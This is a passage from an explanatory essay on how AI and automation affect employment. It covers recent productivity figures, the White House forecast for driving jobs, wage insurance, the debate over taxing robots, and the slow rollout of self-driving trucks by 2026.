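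The supposed slowdown in new tasks is harder to confirm. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) includes two sets of estimates based on new job titles, which move in opposite directions in the 1990s. In data from Autor and colleagues, titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8 percent of work in 1990, and the share roughly tripled to 11.4 percent in 2000 for titles added during the 1990s. Titles added between 2000 and 2018, a period almost twice as long, accounted for 9.9 percent in 2018. Jeffrey Lin, who used different lists of titles, found that the share of new work barely changed between 1980 (8.5 percent) and 1990 (8.2 percent), then roughly halved to 4.4 percent by 2000. Autor and colleagues also estimate that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. That is strong evidence that reinstatement is large over a lifetime, but it doesn't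 show whether reinstatement weakened after 1987.

### Measuring the effects of AI in 2026

Feasibility estimates for AI differ as widely as the earlier ones did. In the exchange with Rotman, Waters noted that McKinsey thought AI could do 60 percent of existing work, while Acemoglu's figure was 20 percent. McKinsey expected AI to add as much as 3.4 percent a year to productivity. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another American think tank, traced much of the dispute over AI and jobs to the questions of how quickly AI will improve and overcome barriers to its adoption, and how quickly it will create new work. Even accurate estimates of what AI can do would not show how quickly it will create new work.

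Productivity growth has clearly improved, but it is not yet unusually high. Waters wrote that it had stayed between 1 and 1.5 percent a year for more than a decade and a half before exceeding 2 percent in 2024. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, it was 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to the average for 1947 to 1987.

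Quarterly figures can make productivity growth look more dramatic. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annualised rate, which is how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year. Productivity actually grew about 0.9 percent in the quarter. For the same quarter a year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports an annualised rate of 4.9 percent, although productivity had risen only 1.9 percent over the previous 12 months.

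These figures don't show how much of the growth is due to AI. Waters thought it was impossible to tell, partly because companies using AI also benefit from their earlier spending on cloud and mobile computing. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) describes consistent growth since the pandemic but suggests that a lack of hiring may be limiting it. Output per hour can rise either because output grows faster than hours or because hours fall. In the third quarter of 2025, business output grew at an annualised 5.4 percent and hours at 0.5 percent. In manufacturing, output has not grown over the current business cycle, and the small gain in productivity came entirely from a fall in hours. Both count as productivity growth, although the first is much better news for workers.

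Rotman had written in 2024 about how to make AI raise productivity. In the exchange with Waters, he called economic growth "the bottom line" for the technology but was cautious about how soon it would come. He found it telling that, in an MIT study Waters had cited, 95 percent of generative AI projects produced no return. He also reported Acemoglu's argument that AI companies were concentrating on products with little relevance to the largest business sectors. Rotman wrote that a factory worker might like to photograph a faulty machine and ask an AI system for advice, but that large technology companies had little interest in such mundane problems. The 95 percent figure, from 2025, is now more than a year old, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. It also measured early returns to companies, which are a poor guide to what will happen to jobs.

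Rotman also worried that large layoffs that companies attributed to AI were short-term attempts to cut costs. A company that has hired too many people, or is losing customers, may prefer to tell investors that it is adopting AI. Such announcements are therefore weak evidence that AI has displaced workers unless the company can show that AI is doing their work.

Payroll records are more reliable than announcements, and economists can use them to compare occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks with those in which it can do few. This method is much like comparing places with more and fewer robots, and has similar limitations. Economists usually measure exposure by estimating which tasks AI could do, which may not reflect where companies use it. The comparison also shows only relative losses. If a software company hires ten fewer programmers and ten more salespeople, programmers do worse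 than salespeople by 20 jobs, but the company hires as many people overall.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* argues that job losses from AI show up before job creation, which makes the net effect hard to measure early on. New tasks can arise inside existing companies, where a new kind of work may not have its own job title for years, and new companies may hire people into familiar occupations. Economists who track only new job titles or only new companies will miss some of this growth. A study that correctly finds a net loss of jobs in 2026 may be a poor guide to the balance ten years later.

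## What uncertain evidence meant for policy

Governments have to decide how to prepare for automation before economists can tell them how many jobs it will eliminate. In December 2016, two months before Rotman's article, Barack Obama's economic and science advisers wrote in the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) that the evidence did not allow specific predictions. They thought AI might change little or might force far more people to find new work, and that policymakers had to be ready for either.

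### The forecast for driving jobs

The Council of Economic Advisers made one numerical forecast of its own, estimating that self-driving vehicles might threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million existing American jobs. Its economists started with 3.7 million jobs that consist largely of driving, then judged what share of each occupation the technology could affect.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2015 | Share threatened |
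|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,678,280 | 80–100% |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 826,510 | 20–60% |
| School and special-client bus drivers | 505,560 | 30–40% |
| Self-employed drivers, such as Uber's | 364,000 | 90–100% |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 180,960 | 60–100% |
| Transit and intercity bus drivers | 168,620 | 60–100% |

School bus drivers have a low share because someone still has to look after the children. Heavy trucks account for more than half of the forecast total.

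The council warned that this feasibility estimate did not subtract any new jobs the technology might create, and that the changes could take years or decades. Some of the press ignored these warnings. New Equipment Digest's *Three Steps to Prepare for the Automated Trucking Revolution* said that self-driving vehicles could replace nearly 3.1 million drivers. It added that delivery drivers could face almost total automation, although the council's range for them was 20 to 60 percent.

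The council was partly to blame, because its economists used "threatened", "displaced" and "substantially altered" almost interchangeably and labelled the shares in their table "replacement weights". The difference matters for policy because a driver whose job changes may need training from an employer, while one whose job disappears needs an income and a new employer.

The total also depends on who counts as a driver. The U.S. Department of Commerce counted 15.5 million workers, one in nine, in occupations that automated vehicles could affect to some degree, but only 3.8 million of them drove people or goods as a primary activity. The council had left out people who drive only a little, such as salespeople and building inspectors, because they would probably benefit from being able to do paperwork while the car drove.

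Even 3.1 million jobs is small compared with ordinary turnover. Shrinking and closing businesses eliminate about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, or roughly 7 million, and other businesses usually add slightly more. But drivers might have trouble finding equally good work. Truck drivers earned more than other people with the same education, and earlier studies had found that workers who lost their jobs in layoffs still earned at least 10 percent less a decade later. The advisers therefore worried more about the speed and concentration of the losses than about the total.

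### Policies that would help in any case

Obama's advisers proposed three strategies. The first was to invest in AI, since productivity growth had fallen to 1 percent a year and they wanted more automation. Jason Furman, who chaired the council, had said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. The second was education, from preschool to retraining for adults. The third was to help people through the transition with stronger unemployment insurance, more bargaining power for workers, and a newer idea called wage insurance.

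Wage insurance makes up part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If a truck driver earning $20 an hour lost that job and found another at $14, a scheme that covered half the gap would add $3 an hour for a limited time. Unlike unemployment benefit, wage insurance pays people only once they are working again.

The advisers wrote that most of these measures would be important even without AI. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, because good preschools are useful whether or not trucks become self-driving. But it doesn't help much in deciding how much to spend. The United States spent 0.1 percent of its national income on job-search help and training in 2014, compared with an average of 0.6 percent in the other OECD countries. Closing that gap would have cost about $90 billion a year, and a government that expected few job losses would be unlikely to spend that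 much.

### How much preparation was worthwhile

The next administration expected few job losses. In March 2017 a journalist asked Steven Mnuchin, Donald Trump's Treasury secretary, about AI taking American jobs. Ausick's *A Single Robot May Cost Up to 6 Workers' Jobs* quotes his answer that it was so far away "that it is not even on my radar screen". He estimated that it was 50 to 100 years away.

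Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called this indefensible and compared it to creationism. He said that almost every economist who had studied the question thought technology had affected wages and employment more than trade had. Summers was talking about technology in general. His claim would have been too strong for robots alone, since Acemoglu and Restrepo found that Chinese imports had eliminated more local jobs than robots had.

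A simpler objection is that preparation takes a long time. A child who started school in 2017 will probably still be working in 2067, when Mnuchin's 50 years end. His answer might justify waiting to expand unemployment insurance, which a government can do fairly quickly, but it is a poor reason to put off changes to schools. He was also speaking only about AI, and industrial robots had already eliminated jobs without using much AI.

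Rob Atkinson, the president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, accepted that machines would replace people but expected the economy to make up for the lost jobs. In ITIF's *Obama Warns Automation Is a Danger to U.S. Jobs* (2017), he argued that more robots in car factories mean cheaper cars, higher sales and some offsetting jobs in the same industry. Driverless trucks would make shipping cheaper, and people would spend the savings on other things, such as home improvement.

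This is the productivity effect, which is small if the machines save little money. At 2015 wages, the country's heavy truck drivers would have earned about $71 billion a year if they all worked full time. Driverless systems that cost 90 percent as much would leave customers and companies only $7 billion more to spend on other things, compared with $57 billion if they cost 20 percent as much. Even if Atkinson is right, a 55-year-old trucker might not be able to get one of the jobs in home improvement.

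At an MIT Technology Review conference, Acemoglu said that societies had to invest in education and welfare services to get the full benefit of robots and AI. He thought that neither time nor cheaper goods would be enough. Middle-aged American men with only a high school diploma earned about 35 percent less, after inflation, than the previous generation had at a similar age. Technology is only one possible reason for this decline, but the decline is hard to reconcile with the view that everyone eventually benefits from growth.

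He also wanted to change which technologies companies develop. He distinguished enabling technologies, such as design software that helps an engineer draw more precisely, from replacing technologies, such as the robots on a car assembly line. In an article for Project Syndicate, he and Restrepo argued that the market favours replacement too much. The large technology companies that pay for most AI research have business models built around automation, and the more they invest in it, the more profitable further investment becomes. Governments encourage this by giving tax breaks for equipment while taxing labour. The two economists wanted public policy to redirect AI towards creating new tasks for people, for example through tools that help nurses tailor treatment to a patient or teachers adapt lessons to a pupil.

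One half of Acemoglu's programme would require officials to predict which technologies will create work, which is difficult. Accounting software, for example, replaces one bookkeeper and makes another more useful. The evidence that new tasks had become scarcer is also mixed. The other half, education and income support, does not depend on such predictions, so it is easier to defend on the evidence of the time.

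### Taxing robots

In early 2017 Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates suggested that a robot doing a person's job should be taxed at a similar level to the person, according to *Taxing robots?* (2017) from the Brussels think tank Bruegel. A government could do this in at least two ways, according to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mind Matters (2020). It could limit or delay the tax deductions companies get when they replace people with machines, or charge a levy equivalent to the payroll taxes on the lost jobs.

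An invented example shows what such a tax could achieve. A worker earns $50,000 a year, and the employer pays another 6.2 percent, or $3,100, in Social Security tax. The employer can save the $53,100 by buying a robot that does the same work. The country loses whatever the robot costs to build and run, but gains whatever the worker then produces in another job, measured here by the new wage.

| Robot's yearly cost | Worker's next wage | Employer's gain | Country's gain |
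|---|---|---|---|
| $52,000 | $50,000 | $1,100 | −$2,000 |
| $40,000 | $50,000 | $13,100 | $10,000 |
| $40,000 | $35,000 | $13,100 | −$5,000 |

At $52,000, the robot costs more than the worker does before payroll tax, and the employer buys it only to avoid that tax. Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, made this argument in a debate with the economics columnist Ryan Avent at an MIT Technology Review conference in June 2019. Somers writes in *The case for taxing robots — or not* that Abbott wanted to "level the playing field" by taxing capital more or labour less. A 6.2 percent tax on the robot would raise its cost to about $55,200, and the employer would keep the worker.

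Abbott also warned that governments could lose hundreds of billions of dollars a year, because about half of federal revenue comes from income taxes and robots don't pay them. This overstates the problem, since the money an employer saves on wages becomes profit or lower prices, and governments tax profits too. They lose only the difference between the tax on the lost wages and the tax on the gains.

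A tax that goes beyond equal treatment needs another justification. *Should we tax robots* (2017), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, asks whether there is any separate reason to tax machines that are good substitutes for people once a government has raised the revenue it needs. One possible reason is that employers ignore the harm to the people they lay off, much as a factory may ignore the harm from its smoke. Axios' *Experts weigh taxing robots to pay for the jobs they take* (2019) includes a similar comparison with fossil fuels.

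In the table, this harm appears when the worker's next job pays only $35,000. The employer still gains $13,100, but the country is worse off. Evidence on how often this happens differs by country. Most of the Americans left jobless by robots stopped looking for work, while many German factory workers moved to new jobs with the same employer. The case for an extra tax is therefore stronger in the United States than in Germany.

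But even there, the tax is poorly targeted. A 6.2 percent levy would not stop an employer from buying a $40,000 robot. Stopping the purchase would take a levy of about a third of the robot's cost, which would also keep the same robot out of places where displaced workers quickly find equally good jobs. Effective retraining and job-search help would address the harm more directly, by raising what the worker earns next. Deciding what to tax would also be hard. Industrial robots are easy to count, but a tax on them alone would favour software that replaces office workers.

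Avent made a different case against the tax. He said automation had cost far fewer jobs than people feared, that most people work in services, where there are few robots, and that employment was at record levels in Japan, Germany and South Korea, which have many robots. National employment figures can't show what would have happened with fewer robots, but they make an emergency tax hard to justify. Atkinson went further and, according to Axios, wanted a tax credit for companies that invest in robots. His think tank argued that a robot tax would slow growth in output and wages.

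In MIT Technology Review's *Should we tax robots*, Rotman agreed that a tax would not solve the problem of lost jobs, but he did not find the idea radical. If governments would not tax robots, he wrote, they would have to think seriously about who would own them. He thought governments should at least remove tax incentives that favour robots over people, and he counted the deductions that companies get as equipment loses value among them. This is only partly right, because companies can deduct wages as well, and usually sooner. The stronger examples are payroll taxes, which apply only to people, and the combination of fast write-offs with deductions for interest on money borrowed to buy machines.

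About 70 percent of the audience voted against a robot tax, although Abbott and Avent agreed that governments should shift some of the tax burden from labour to capital. Seamans writes in *No, Robots Should Not Be Taxed* that the European Union had already considered and rejected a tax on firms that use robots. In the United States, however, the presidential candidate Andrew Yang proposed a tax on automation to fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

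### Self-driving trucks, ten years on

Trucking is a good test of these arguments because people made specific forecasts about it. In March 2017 Lior Ron, a co-founder of the self-driving truck company Otto, said he expected driverless trucks to be routine on American freeways within ten years. He did not predict widespread job losses, according to *In 10 Years, Artificial Intelligence Will Transform Trucking, Says Otto Exec* (Vanian, 2017). He thought people would spend less time on long freeway journeys but would still drive in cities, where pedestrians and junctions make automation harder. Uber, which had bought Otto, was also working on self-driving cars for cities, so this division of labour might not have lasted.

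No driverless trucks were in regular service to study, so *Preparing U.S. Workers and Employers for an Autonomous Vehicle Future* (Groshen, Helper and colleagues, 2018) drew on earlier waves of disruption, including the introduction of autopilots.

Ron's ten years end in March 2027, and his forecast looks too optimistic. Driverless trucks now carry freight for paying customers, mainly in Texas and neighbouring states, but *Aurora Driverless Tractor Trailer on I-45* (Herger, 2026) still called them a rarity on public roads in October. Aurora, a leading developer, was operating only 10 in December 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix*, and then temporarily reduced its fleet to prepare for new hardware. In July, Aurora (2026) said it was on course to finish the year with 200.

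Platform Aeronaut's *Federal carrier records* (2026) gives a rough upper limit for the larger group. At the end of August, six developers of self-driving trucks, including Aurora, had 271 registered trucks between them, with or without a person on board. They also had 346 registered drivers, more than one per truck. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's trucks had covered 440,000 miles on their own by June. A human driver averaging 50 miles an hour would need about 800 11-hour shifts to drive that far.

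These numbers are far too small to have noticeably affected the pay or employment of well over a million truck drivers, so any large change in either since 2015 must have other causes. The White House economists were right to warn that adoption could take decades. Mnuchin was wrong about how far away the technology was, but what happened to truckers' jobs in the first nine years was closer to what he expected than to what readers of the 3.1 million figure might have feared.

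The next nine years may be different. Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that driverless trucks will become cheaper per mile than human-driven ones in 2028. The developer Bot Auto says its trucks are already cheaper on a route between Houston and Dallas. According to Transport Topics, Raquel Urtasun, who runs the developer Waabi, told an industry conference that the main constraint was building enough trucks rather than finding customers. Aurora expected its manufacturing partner to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October.

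If driverless trucks are only slightly cheaper at first, workers would lose jobs before the offsetting jobs Atkinson expects are created. Trucks that can run through the night could bring those jobs sooner, because faster delivery is valuable apart from any savings in cost.

State governments have mostly dealt with self-driving trucks through road rules. According to Aurora, most states allow companies to deploy them, and California joined the majority in 2026. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reported that Aurora and its competitor Kodiak in August received the state's first permits to test the trucks, days after the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued to have the rules repealed. Blocking the trucks would protect drivers for as long as the ban lasted, but the state would give up any savings. With wage insurance, the state could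 allow the trucks and compensate some of the drivers, if the insurance was in place in time.

A government that waits for clear evidence of job losses before setting up a programme could have little time to do it. Suppose manufacturers build 1,000 driverless trucks in the first year and double production every year, and each truck does the work of two drivers because it needs no rest. After five years, the trucks would be doing less than 4 percent of the work of the 1.7 million heavy truck drivers of 2015, which would be hard to detect in employment statistics. After seven years they would be doing 15 percent, and after nine years 61 percent. Production is unlikely to double for that long, but if growth were anything like this fast, the government would have only two or three years to act once the losses were clear.
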